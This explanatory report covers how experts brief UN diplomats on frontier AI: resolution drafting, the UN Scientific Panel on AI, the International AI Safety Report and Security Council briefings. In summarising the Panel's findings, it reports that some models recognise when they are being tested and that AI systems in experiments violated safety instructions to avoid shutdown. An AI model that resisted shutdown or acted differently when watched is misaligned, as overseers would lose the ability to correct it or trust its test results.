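# How Technical Experts Brief Diplomats on Frontier AI, and Whether Briefings Change Negotiated Texts

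## How UN texts on AI are negotiated and where experts come in

Diplomats, most of them generalists, negotiate most of the UN's texts on artificial intelligence (AI) in New York and Geneva. They learn about the technology from briefings. A briefing is any organised event or document through which an expert informs diplomats, from a public statement to the Security Council to a private meeting at a country's permanent mission (its standing office at the UN). Many briefings are now about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents built on them. Others are about autonomous weapons, the field in which technical experts have advised AI negotiators longest.

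A diplomat can find a briefing convincing and still agree to a text that doesn't reflect it. Judging whether briefings change negotiated texts therefore requires knowing who drafts the text at each stage and when it becomes too late to change it. Companies, universities and campaign groups take part in AI talks, but Natorski (2025) argues in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that states keep the decisive say over the agenda, the negotiation and how commitments are carried out. Experts can therefore get wording into a UN text only through a government or a chair whom governments have accepted.

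### Where governments discuss AI

The General Assembly in New York has 193 members with one vote each. It divides its agenda between the plenary and six Main Committees, and no single one of them handles all AI issues. AI comes up in the First Committee, which handles disarmament, and in the Second, which handles economic questions. The plenary adopted the 2025 resolution that set up the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel), made up of experts, and a yearly meeting on AI governance, the Global Dialogue. The Security Council, which has fifteen members, also hears experts on AI, and unlike the Assembly it can make decisions that bind every UN member.

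The talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Their working body is the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), whose members, despite the name, are government delegations. The Global Dialogue also held its first meeting in Geneva, in July 2026. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, runs its AI for Good summit there, a large conference where governments do not negotiate a resolution.

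The choice of city affects which states hear from experts. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that every state has a mission in New York, but some have none in Geneva. When the General Assembly held two days of consultations on autonomous weapons in New York in May 2025, 96 states took part. The programme included expert briefings on technical, legal and ethical questions, each followed by a discussion between states and experts.

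### A resolution from mandate to adoption

A General Assembly resolution starts with a mandate, usually a line in an earlier resolution or an item that a government has placed on the agenda. The 2025 AI resolution got its mandate from the Global Digital Compact, which governments agreed in 2024. Whoever drafts that earlier line controls the text at this stage. Experts can influence whether the subject comes up and how broad it is, for instance whether a process on AI will cover military uses.

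Only member states and the Assembly's president may table, or formally submit, a draft, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' handbook on the Assembly. Most drafts begin with one government, called the main sponsor. Other delegations can press for changes, but the sponsors make them, according to *Action Phase*, a United Nations guide to the Assembly's decision-making. When the Assembly has asked its president to lead the consultations, the president appoints one or more ambassadors to run them. Two ambassadors who share the job are called co-facilitators. In 2025, they came from Costa Rica and Spain.

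Co-facilitators normally collect views before they draft. In 2025, according to the calendar on the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* page, they first consulted governments on 17 January. Outside organisations could send written submissions from 1 to 21 February and met the co-facilitators on 18 February. The co-facilitators issued an elements paper, an outline of what the resolution should contain, on 28 February and the zero draft, the first full text, on 19 March. Outside experts therefore had three weeks to write, and the drafters had one week between the submission deadline and the outline. Experts have the most room to influence the text before the zero draft, because no government has yet defended or attacked any particular wording. IISD (2026) reported the same order in a review of the UN's economic and social bodies, where governments had until 4 May to comment in writing on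 a zero draft that the co-facilitators were to introduce on 1 May.

UNITAR, the UN's training institute, advises facilitators to build the zero draft from agreed language, which means wording that governments have already accepted in earlier resolutions. Delegations also usually fall back on it when they cannot agree on new wording. So a technical term that the Assembly has never used starts at a disadvantage, whatever its merits, and experts have an easier task if they can express their findings in familiar UN phrases.

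The chair next takes delegates through the zero draft passage by passage in a first reading, as the United Nations' *Drafting Resolutions* guide sets out. If nobody proposes a change to a passage, it counts as provisionally agreed. If delegates cannot settle a dispute in reasonable time, the chair puts square brackets around the contested words and moves on. A second reading deals only with the brackets, and further readings follow until none remain. Between rounds, the drafters may circulate a compilation text that labels each proposal with the name of the government that made it.

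From here on, governments propose wording and the co-facilitators choose what goes into the next revision. Outside experts cannot propose wording in the room, so they need a delegation to adopt theirs. Governments can also bring experts into their own delegations, since Rule 25 of the Assembly's rules of procedure, reprinted in UNITAR's *Guidelines for United Nations Resolutions* (2020), lets a delegation include as many technical advisers and experts as it requires. Experts can also help when delegates are stuck. In the 2025 weapons talks, as Bruun and colleagues recount, a suggestion from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) became the basis for compromise wording on whether to keep the word "lethal".

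Experts' chance to influence the text narrows quickly. In 2025 governments read the zero draft five times between 1 April and 12 May. The first revision (Rev1) came out on 15 May, Rev2 on 4 June, Rev3 on 24 June and Rev4 on 17 July. Outside organisations had an information session on 2 April, the day after the first reading, and the UN's list of key dates shows no later one. Private contact may well have continued. But a strong convention discourages delegates from reopening passages they have provisionally agreed, so an expert who brings a new finding in June has to fit it into the text still in brackets, which marks wording not yet agreed.

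The last step before adoption is often a silence procedure, in which the text counts as agreed unless a government objects by a deadline. For the AI resolution, the two co-facilitators, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), sent Rev4 to all missions on 17 July and set the deadline at 1 p.m. the next day. The period was longer, at least 72 hours, when the Assembly used silence to take decisions without meeting during the pandemic, and a government could ask for a vote during or after it, according to the United Nations' *Decision-making of the General Assembly by a vote* (2020). By this stage, an expert can affect only whether a government objects, and few governments would put a finished package at risk over a technical point.

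The remaining steps are mostly clerical. The Secretariat edits and translates the draft, and the UN's guidance on submitting proposals forbids its editors to change the meaning (United Nations, 2017). But if a resolution would cost money, the Secretary-General must first estimate how much, and the Fifth Committee, which handles the budget, must consider the estimate. An expert's proposal for a new body or study therefore also goes before a second set of negotiators, who examine its cost.

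In the Main Committees, by contrast, a sponsor usually tables a draft before negotiating it, so an expert who wants to shape the opening text has to know the sponsor beforehand. States are also responsible for resolutions at the Human Rights Council in Geneva, where, according to UN Today, sponsors consult widely before producing a zero draft.

### Instructions from capitals

Delegates negotiate on instructions, usually from their foreign ministry, though other ministries may have had a say. In the Swiss handbook's mock resolution about chocolate, the United States, Japan and others promise to come back on one paragraph after checking with their health ministries. For a text on AI, the ministry consulted might be the one for industry, science or defence. A paragraph is "agreed ad referendum" when delegates accept it in principle but are waiting for final approval from home. The silence procedure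 gives governments time to approve a whole text in the same way.

A delegate persuaded by a briefing can do little alone. She can report the argument to her capital and ask for new instructions. She can let a phrase pass if her instructions do not mention it, or choose between two wordings when her capital would accept both. She cannot accept a sentence that her ministry has told her to refuse, so an expert who briefs only the mission may not reach the people who decide. If the deadline is 1 p.m. tomorrow, ministry officials have hardly any time to read a technical paper, let alone reconsider their position. In the Security Council, comments on a draft sometimes have to go back to capitals, according to Global Issues' *Journey of a Security Council resolution* (2024).

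Diplomats' instructions vary in detail, and a briefing probably has the most influence where they are least detailed. The Assembly's agenda grew from 120 items and sub-items in 1946 to 335 in 2016, and Vlcek, in *Who cares about the UN General Assembly?*, notes that small delegations lack the staff to sit in every meeting. Such a delegation may have no instructions on a given AI paragraph, so an expert can supply wording that a large ministry would draft for itself. Small missions can still be worth briefing. Arias, in research described by Lehigh University, argues that economic and military power is harder to use in the early, less visible stages of UN policymaking than at the final vote. Arias cites Costa Rica, which steered a resolution on the right to a clean environment through the Assembly over the opposition of China and other major powers.

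### Consensus and voting

A text passes by consensus when no delegation formally objects. Governments that dislike parts of it can stay silent and explain their reservations afterwards. According to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, roughly 80% of General Assembly resolutions pass this way. AI resolutions at first did too. The Assembly adopted the first one, a United States draft of March 2024, without a vote, as SAPO24 reported in *ONU aprova primeira resolução para Inteligência Artificial mais segura e fiável*. It did the same with the 2025 resolution, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

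Agreement has since weakened. In February 2026 the United States called for a recorded vote on the appointment of the Panel's members, which the Assembly approved by 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. On 24 November 2026 the Second Committee approved a Russian draft on support for the Panel and the Global Dialogue by 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). The plenary is due to consider it in December. Voting was already the norm in disarmament. In 2025 the First Committee voted on 49 of its 63 texts, and the Assembly then adopted the one on military AI by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions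 of Its First Committee*.

Abstentions do not count towards a majority, so a draft can pass with support from fewer than half the governments taking part. The Russian draft passed with 79 votes in favour, 44% of the 178 governments that voted or abstained. Under the two-thirds rule, which the Assembly applies to recommendations on peace and security, it would have needed 91 of the 136 votes cast for or against.

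If a text is to be adopted by consensus, an expert's proposed sentence must be one that no government will block, whereas in a vote it needs only a majority. The possibility of a vote matters even when nobody calls one. According to the United Nations guide, a delegation that holds out too long may provoke a vote and lose it, and the majority may then withdraw the concessions it had made to reach agreement. Other delegations that want to keep their concessions will press the holdout to give way.

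The CCW lacks that pressure, because any one of its 128 member states can block a proposal (The News International, *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'*, 2026). In October 2026, 163 states backed a First Committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument on autonomous weapons, according to an ICRC statement (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). A month later in Geneva, some delegations objected to the verb "negotiate", and the meeting settled for "develop" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). It is not clear that better briefings would have kept "negotiate" in the text, since the dispute was over whether governments wanted to be bound.

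### How much force a text has

A treaty has the most force because it binds the states that join it. A General Assembly resolution is considerably weaker. It only makes recommendations to governments, except when it sets what they pay into the UN budget. But it also instructs the UN's own staff, so the Assembly can use one to create a panel, request a report or convene a meeting. (Security Council resolutions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, by contrast, can bind all members.) A co-chairs' summary is weaker still. The chairs of a meeting write it, and governments neither negotiate it nor can be held to it later. A national statement commits at most the government that makes it.

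Force also varies within a resolution. The preambular paragraphs give reasons and can be somewhat vague, while the numbered operative paragraphs contain what the Assembly has decided. "Calls upon" is stronger than "requests", "urges" is stronger still, and "demands" is rare. When the Assembly "takes note of" a report, including a scientific one, it acknowledges receiving the report without approving or disapproving of it.

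Experts can generally influence a national statement more easily than a resolution. One interested diplomat, with a superior's approval, can put an expert's sentence into a national statement within days. To get the same sentence into a resolution, nearly two hundred governments must tolerate it, or at least a majority of those voting. Many national statements that echo an expert are therefore weak evidence of what governments will agree to together.

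### Four tests for saying that a briefing changed a text

Researchers studying environmental treaties faced this problem earlier. Betsill and Corell (2001), in *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations*, proposed that a non-governmental organisation has influence when it intentionally transmits information that alters what negotiators do. This is hard to establish because nobody can observe what the negotiators would have done without the information. Andresen and Gulbrandsen noted that studies had often confused influence with access, activities or resources. People assessing AI briefings can make the same mistake if they treat a full room of ambassadors or a busy programme of events as evidence of influence, when these show only access and activity.

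Successive drafts permit a stricter check. A claim that a briefing changed a text is reasonably strong if it passes four tests:

1. **Timing.** The expert made the proposal before the wording appeared in a draft.
2. **Wording.** The draft matches the proposal closely, in some feature specific enough that chance or common UN phrasing does not explain it.
3. **Access.** The people holding the pen had received the proposal, in writing or in person.
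4. **No prior demand.** No government was already asking for the same thing.

An invented case shows why the last is needed. Suppose a research institute writes to two co-facilitators on 3 March, proposing that AI developers report serious incidents within 72 hours. Its director explains the idea to both ambassadors over lunch. The zero draft, released on 2 April, encourages developers to do this, and the institute announces that it has shaped a UN resolution. The timing, wording and access all support its claim. But one government had asked for the same deadline in its written comments in January, copying the figure from its national law. That request gave the co-facilitators enough reason to include the paragraph even if the institute had never approached them. The institute may still have helped, perhaps by assuring them that the deadline was workable, but nobody could tell from the drafts.

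That result could mislead, because the government might have taken the 72-hour figure from the same institute years earlier, while writing the national law. The institute's influence would then be real, but it would have happened in the capital, and one would have to run the tests again on the national law to detect it. The tests can also miss influence because private advice leaves the record of who proposed what incomplete, drafters paraphrase, and an expert who persuades a delegation not to propose a bad sentence leaves no evidence in any draft.

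## The UN Scientific Panel on AI and its reports

The General Assembly created the Scientific Panel to inform governments and gave its annual report a fixed place in the Global Dialogue, so its members, unlike most experts, don't have to ask for a meeting to brief diplomats. But they have no more right than other outside experts to propose wording for a resolution. They can influence negotiated texts only if governments read the Panel's reports, believe them and use them in drafts.

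### The mandate

The UN General Assembly established the Panel through *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution of 26 August. The Panel assesses existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and must publish one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report each year. For example, it can tell governments that AI companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, but it is not supposed to recommend that governments require independent tests.

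The Panel may also issue thematic briefs, which are short papers on one question, whenever it thinks them necessary. Tony Oweke writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that these briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. Oweke, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, previously negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. The Panel issued a brief in September 2026 and is considering others on subjects including child safety, the environment and financial markets.

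The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs. They can form working groups and consult outside experts informally. The co-chairs update the Assembly's plenary on the Panel's work up to twice a year and hear governments' views. Governments can use these exchanges to press for a topic, but the resolution gives them no power to edit what the Panel writes. No UN office reviews or approves the findings, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel. Governments do have some influence over the Panel as a whole, because the Assembly may decide whether and how it continues when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in 2027.

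The Panel's mandate excludes military AI. In February 2026 a reporter asked the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, how the Panel would deal with AI in war zones such as Gaza. Guterres said he hoped it would clarify what weapons technologies existed and how armies were using them, according to the United Nations transcript. Five months later the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) left military AI out of its preliminary report, citing the resolution. The Panel interpreted the exclusion as also covering the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse. Delegates in the autonomous weapons talks therefore have to get their technical advice elsewhere.

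### Members and the vote to appoint them

Guterres opened a public call for candidates in September 2025. The post is unpaid, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the applications, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Guterres then recommended 40 candidates to the Assembly, which had asked for outstanding expertise, a range of disciplines, and geographical and gender balance. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff were ineligible.

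The Panel has 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries. Most are university researchers in computing, but the members also include a philosopher, a physician and a former chief economist of Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. All serve for three years in a personal capacity, so they do not speak for their governments or employers. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, they elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and winner of the 2018 Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and winner of the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

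Member states approved the appointments to the Panel on 12 February 2026 by a recorded vote of 117 to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 did not vote. According to the United Nations account of the meeting, the US delegate objected to the Panel "with sovereignty in mind" and called it, together with the Global Dialogue, a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. Euronews (2026) identified her as Lauren Lovelace and quoted her as saying that AI governance "is not a matter for the UN to dictate".

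This was an objection to the UN's role in AI, so better science would not resolve it. Two American professors, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, sit on the Panel, but they cannot speak for their government. The United States, which has the most computing power for AI, had rejected this channel before the Panel published anything.

Governments that supported the Panel wanted different things from it. China's delegate asked it to treat capacity-building in poorer countries as a "core issue". Britain's delegate urged its members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion.

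### How the members wrote the preliminary report

According to Oweke, the resolution contains almost nothing on working methods because governments could not agree on a longer set of rules. The members therefore had to invent their procedures while writing. They held more than 60 virtual meetings and a three-day meeting in Madrid in April, according to the panel's website. At the launch on 1 July, Ressa told reporters that they had written the report in about a month and a half and that its figures ran through May. The preliminary report describes wider consultation with external experts as a later step.

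The UN's digital technologies office coordinates the Panel's secretariat, in which the ITU and UNESCO also take part. Three people from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting, and nine rapporteurs came from UN bodies, including the human rights office. To protect the Panel's independence, the editors answered to it on substance. Drafting support still goes somewhat further than governments had wanted. Oweke writes that they wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical help, partly because its agencies compete with one another for mandates and money.

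Ressa gave the fullest account of the standard for including a finding at the launch. According to the United Nations transcript, Ressa said that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and the most negotiation among members, and that what survived was "the minimum we all agree on". The report's disclaimer describes a looser standard, a "broad consensus" in which no member is expected to endorse every point. One firm dissenter could keep a finding out under Ressa's standard, but not necessarily under the disclaimer's. The report does not explain how many members had to agree or mark which findings they disputed most, so a delegate who wants to quote a sentence in a negotiation can't tell whether all 40 experts stand behind it.

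### What the Panel found

The preliminary report covers seven domains:

- AI science, advances and trajectories
- applications in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

The Panel found that AI capabilities are improving quickly and that progress may be accelerating. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions written to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. According to one study, the length of software task that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. Companies have also begun to use AI to build AI. Developers reportedly generate 75% of their new code with it, and some forecasters expect this to speed up progress further.

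Methods for testing and controlling AI systems have not kept up. Some models can recognise when they are being tested, so a good result in a safety test may not predict how a model will behave in use. In laboratory experiments, AI systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The Panel concluded that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will follow instructions. It also concluded that the risk of loss of control, in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system, grows as agents act more independently. Governments have few ways to check any of this themselves, because their experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

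The Panel's most concrete recent case concerns security. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Firefox's developers used advanced models to help fix 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. This ability can help defenders repair software and attackers break into it, and the Panel drew attention to how much depends on AI companies' own decisions about who gets access.

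Much of the report concerns who benefits from AI. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. Private firms produced 91% of notable models in 2025. More than 7,000 languages are in use worldwide, but models work well in only a few. In Tigrinya, spoken by 7 to 9 million people in Eritrea and Ethiopia, a machine translation turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The Panel found the clearest gains where people had adapted AI to a defined task and local conditions. In India, AI has helped screen over 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The screening saved patients' sight because clinics were already in place to treat them.

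The chatbot's design also mattered. In an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in mathematics practice than those without AI, and those with a tutoring version that gave guided hints did 127% better. In a later assessment, the ordinary chatbot's users underperformed, but the tutoring version reduced that harm.

The Panel also listed subjects on which it could not draw confident conclusions. It does not know whether productivity gains on single tasks will add up across an economy, or what will happen to jobs. Relative employment has fallen by roughly 15% among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data show almost no effect. AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but the size of that risk is poorly understood. Data on AI's environmental impact lack a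 common standard, and researchers know little about the full effects of its supply chain or how millions of private conversations with chatbots change a society.

The most awkward gap for negotiators is in the evidence on governance. The Panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to voluntary codes, and found little to show which of them work. An expert can tell a delegate with some confidence that models may behave differently when they are being tested, but has much less evidence about which clause in a resolution would help.

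It is also hard to describe a problem without implying a remedy. When a reporter at the launch asked why the Panel had not proposed an international body to examine models before release, both co-chairs replied that recommendations were not their job. Ressa argued that this restraint made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila. Yet the Panel wrote that legal incentives "are needed for companies to develop safer systems", and that a UN-based platform was "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists. It also suggested that a Global Fund on AI that Guterres had proposed may help with financing. A co-facilitator could copy such sentences into a draft with little change. They are also the easiest for a sceptical government to attack, because they contain a policy preference as well as a finding.

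### How the report reached delegations

The co-chairs, Bengio and Ressa, met the General Assembly in New York on 19 June, before delegates saw the report. Bengio recalled many questions about the concentration of power, national sovereignty and the gap between countries with and without AI, and said these subjects were clearly central for the member states.

The report went to every government on the morning of 1 July, New York time, five days before the Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on Monday 6 July. It was already afternoon in Geneva, so missions there had two full working days and a weekend to read nearly 60 pages. The summary was available in all six official UN languages, but the full text was available only in English and French, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. Ministries working in Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish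 therefore had only the three-page summary in their own language. Many delegations probably relied on the summary or on the co-chairs' remarks, which reduced the findings to three headlines: the pace is not slowing, power is concentrating and control is not guaranteed.

Two days gave delegates little time to get new instructions from their capitals, but this mattered less than it would have in a negotiation because the Dialogue ends only in a co-chairs' summary. A delegate could still add a figure from the report to a national statement. More than 30 Panel members were also due in Geneva, according to the United Nations (2026) launch announcement, so delegates could question the people who wrote the findings.

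### Comparison with the climate and biodiversity panels

Governments have used scientific panels for decades, and the best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Its counterpart for biodiversity is the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES). In both, experts assess evidence and write reports, but governments take part at several stages, as Oweke describes. The AI Panel's founding resolution gives governments no comparable role.

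| | IPCC | IPBES | AI Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a cycle | Six to seven years | Three years | One year |
| Who decides the rules of procedure | A plenary of governments | A plenary of governments | The Panel itself |
| Do governments help to define the questions? | Yes | Yes | No formal role |
| Do governments review drafts? | Yes | Yes | No formal role |
| Do governments approve the summary for policymakers? | Yes, line by line | Yes | No |

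The obvious advantage of the AI Panel's design is speed, since an assessment that took six years would describe systems that nobody used any more. The Panel published less than five months after its appointment, but its figures still aged quickly. In July it gave a figure of 45% on Humanity's Last Exam. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 74.2%, with the model using tools.

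Bengio defended the lack of government approval on other grounds, telling reporters that mixing evidence with preferences distorts the truth. He cited the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries and said people who had seen it had advised the Panel to keep science and policy apart. Oweke agrees that climate politics has made IPCC approval increasingly difficult.

Governments approve IPCC summaries line by line, so they cannot easily treat the sentences as the opinion of outsiders, and the approved text comes close to being agreed language. The AI Panel's findings don't go through this approval. A delegate who quotes them can appeal only to the experts' authority, and another delegate can reply that no government ever accepted the sentence. The AI Panel can therefore publish stronger and more current findings than the IPCC's procedure would allow, but governments have to do more to agree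 on them later, in the negotiation.

### Legitimacy and credibility

Oweke argues that such a panel needs both political legitimacy and scientific credibility, and that the two are in tension. Governments see a panel as legitimate when it responds to their priorities and understands their circumstances. Its credibility depends on rigorous methods and the freedom to publish findings governments would rather not read. Too much government involvement can compromise the science, but governments may ignore the findings if they are shut out altogether.

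*UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had addressed the same difficulty while governments were still negotiating the Panel's design. It proposed a council of 40 member states alongside a committee of 15 to 20 technical experts, to combine rigour with political support. The adopted resolution has no such council. Developing countries had wanted a light link to governments, but richer countries opposed any channel for government influence.

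Three weeks before the report came out, Oweke wrote that to be legitimate, the Panel would have to make procedural decisions transparently, be demonstrably independent and include a range of perspectives in its reports. To be credible, it would have to choose evidence and review drafts rigorously, and keep pace with the technology.

The Panel did well on two of these. Its members come from every UN region, and the report covers languages, agriculture and dependence on foreign technology at length, which are priorities for developing countries. The Panel also worked fast, but it did poorly on procedure. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, found no published account of how the members assessed evidence, ranked topics or resolved disagreements. The British delegate had asked for a similar account in February.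 Tucker and colleagues argue that the Panel smoothed over disputes that its mandate required it to document, and they want it to present competing positions and the strength of the evidence for each.

Critics also think the report gave frontier AI and catastrophic risk too much prominence, in line with the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. The full text only partly supports this criticism, since most of its seven domains deal largely with other topics. The criticism applies better to the launch, where the central warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with capabilities. A published method for ranking topics would let readers judge whether the evidence justified that emphasis.

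The Panel can repair these faults before its next annual report, due in May 2027. In Oweke's framework, a panel earns legitimacy by how it works, but the United States rejected the Panel because it is a UN body, which better procedures cannot change. They might still strengthen the Panel's standing with the 117 governments that voted for it and the 72 that did not vote.

### Members from technology companies

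Governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over the Panel, but broadly agreed that it should be free of influence from large technology companies. However, four of the 40 members have their main jobs at American ones. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce. Oweke therefore doubts whether the Panel can be free of the companies' influence, and adds that some of these firms have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their employees.

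The concern extends beyond American firms. Andrei Neznamov, the Russian member, is a managing director at Sberbank. Ukraine's delegate said his links to a state-owned bank and other Russian institutions were a potential conflict of interest, and gave this as the reason for Ukraine's reservations.

There is a reasonable case for having such members. Companies hold much of the knowledge about frontier models, and a panel drawn only from universities might misjudge how developers build and test them. The UN's answer to the risk is a set of safeguards:

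- Members serve in a personal capacity and promise, as UN "experts on mission", not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source.
- They must disclose financial, professional and personal interests when nominated and throughout their term. An earlier draft of the resolution, published by the United Nations (2025), had only encouraged disclosure.
- No more than two members may come from the same organisation.

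Guterres said at the Panel's first meeting that these conflict-of-interest safeguards would help keep its advice impartial and trusted (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*).

The Panel would be more convincing if outsiders could check its members' interests, but its preliminary report contains no individual declarations of interest. Tucker and colleagues note that the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps its declarations confidential but has a standing committee to review them. Tucker and colleagues want the AI Panel to publish full declarations and set up a committee with rules on when a member must step aside. They also complain that the Panel names its donors (Germany,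 Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but does not disclose how much each gave or on what conditions.

None of this is evidence that companies shaped the findings, as Tucker and colleagues acknowledge. The text is often unwelcome to the industry. For instance, the Panel wrote that assurance about safety depends largely on developers' goodwill, and that many decisions of public importance are made inside private firms. Industry influence could also lead members to soften or leave out a sentence, which nobody outside the Panel could detect without records of the drafting.

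The Panel's reliance on company evidence may be the bigger problem, and disclosure would not solve it. Tucker and colleagues note that the Panel criticises developers for assessing their own systems, yet takes many of its claims about capabilities from tests by developers or groups close to them. Even a panel with no company employees would have this problem, because few others have access to the most advanced models.

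### The International AI Safety Report

Delegates can also draw on a second large assessment, the International AI Safety Report. The British government commissioned it as host of the first AI Safety Summit, in 2023, and chose Bengio to lead it. The UK's AI Safety Institute housed the secretariat, and the UK agreed with the participating countries to keep providing one until the report had a long-term international host (UK government, 2025). An interim edition came out in 2024, the first full one in January 2025 and the second in early 2026.

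The Safety Report has a narrower mandate than the Panel. Its interim edition, DSIT's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), reviewed research on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. The Panel's remit also covers opportunities, and its members wrote about crop forecasting and mathematics teaching as well as dangerous capabilities. The Safety Report was written primarily for the governments in the summit process, while the Panel answers to the UN General Assembly, in which every member state has a seat. The chair was ultimately responsible for the interim edition's text, whereas the Panel presents its findings as the broad consensus of its 40 members.

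The Panel and the Safety Report overlap most on the testing and control of general-purpose models. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* says the 2026 Safety Report described an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. The Safety Report also found that it was unclear whether current safeguards would work for more capable systems. The Panel reached very similar conclusions five months later.

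That agreement is weaker confirmation than it may look to a delegate, because the two assessments are not independent. Bengio led the Safety Report and co-chairs the Panel, which repeatedly cites the 2026 report. The Panel cites it on the reliance of safety assurance on developers, the difficulty of controlling open models, and the "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act before the evidence is in or wait until it may be too late. The overlap also makes it harder to trace a phrase to its source. If "evidence dilemma" appeared in a UN draft after July 2026, the drafters could have taken it from the Panel, the Safety Report or a government that had read either one.

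## Scientists and company heads before the Security Council

Yoshua Bengio has briefed the Security Council twice. In September 2025 he presented findings from the International AI Safety Report, and a year later he returned as co-chair of the Scientific Panel. In both roles, like any outside expert, he could speak only if that month's Council president wanted him to and the other members agreed. The presidency passes to a different member every month.

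### How an outsider gets the floor

Each president can hold a "signature event" on a subject it chooses. South Korea picked AI for its turn in September 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a preview by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that tracks the Council's work. The president also proposes the briefers and circulates a concept note, a short paper explaining the meeting's subject and purpose. South Korea's ambassador sent the note on 18 September, six days before the debate. According to the United Nations notice, the aim was to let governments exchange views. Delegations did not have to negotiate a text, so each needed only a statement for its minister or ambassador to read.

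The formal invitation takes a few seconds. Rule 39 of the Council's provisional rules of procedure allows it to invite people it considers competent to supply information. In the United Nations transcript of the 2025 debate, the president proposes inviting everyone on a list, hears no objection and moves on. If a member objected, the Council could vote. Because the question is procedural, nine votes would be enough to approve the invitation, and no permanent member could veto it.

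The choice of experts therefore depends heavily on who holds the presidency. In December 2024 the United States invited Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University. South Korea's briefers included Yejin Choi, also of Stanford, who told the Council that she had grown up in South Korea. Two Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, were invited to the 2026 meeting under France, according to a source quoted in The Straits Times' *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI this week, sources say*. But Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) names four speakers from outside government, none from a Chinese company. It is unclear why, but as a result every company the Council heard from was American.

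Briefers get only a few minutes before members read their statements in turn. LeCun's briefing runs to about 900 words in the United Nations transcript, or six to seven minutes of speech. In that time a briefer can give ministers a warning, a memorable example and a short list of requests, and a company head can make a public promise. There is no time to go through the evidence, but a briefer can say where to find it, as Bengio did in 2025 when he referred members to a UN brief on technology for verifying AI agreements.

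Disagreements between experts are harder to convey. LeCun told the Council in 2024 that there was no evidence that current AI posed an existential risk. Nine months later, Bengio told it that AI might one day operate irreversibly outside anyone's control. These claims don't strictly contradict each other, since LeCun was describing existing systems and Bengio future ones. But LeCun also said superintelligent systems would remain under human control, while Bengio said scientists did not know how to ensure this, and neither had to respond to the other.

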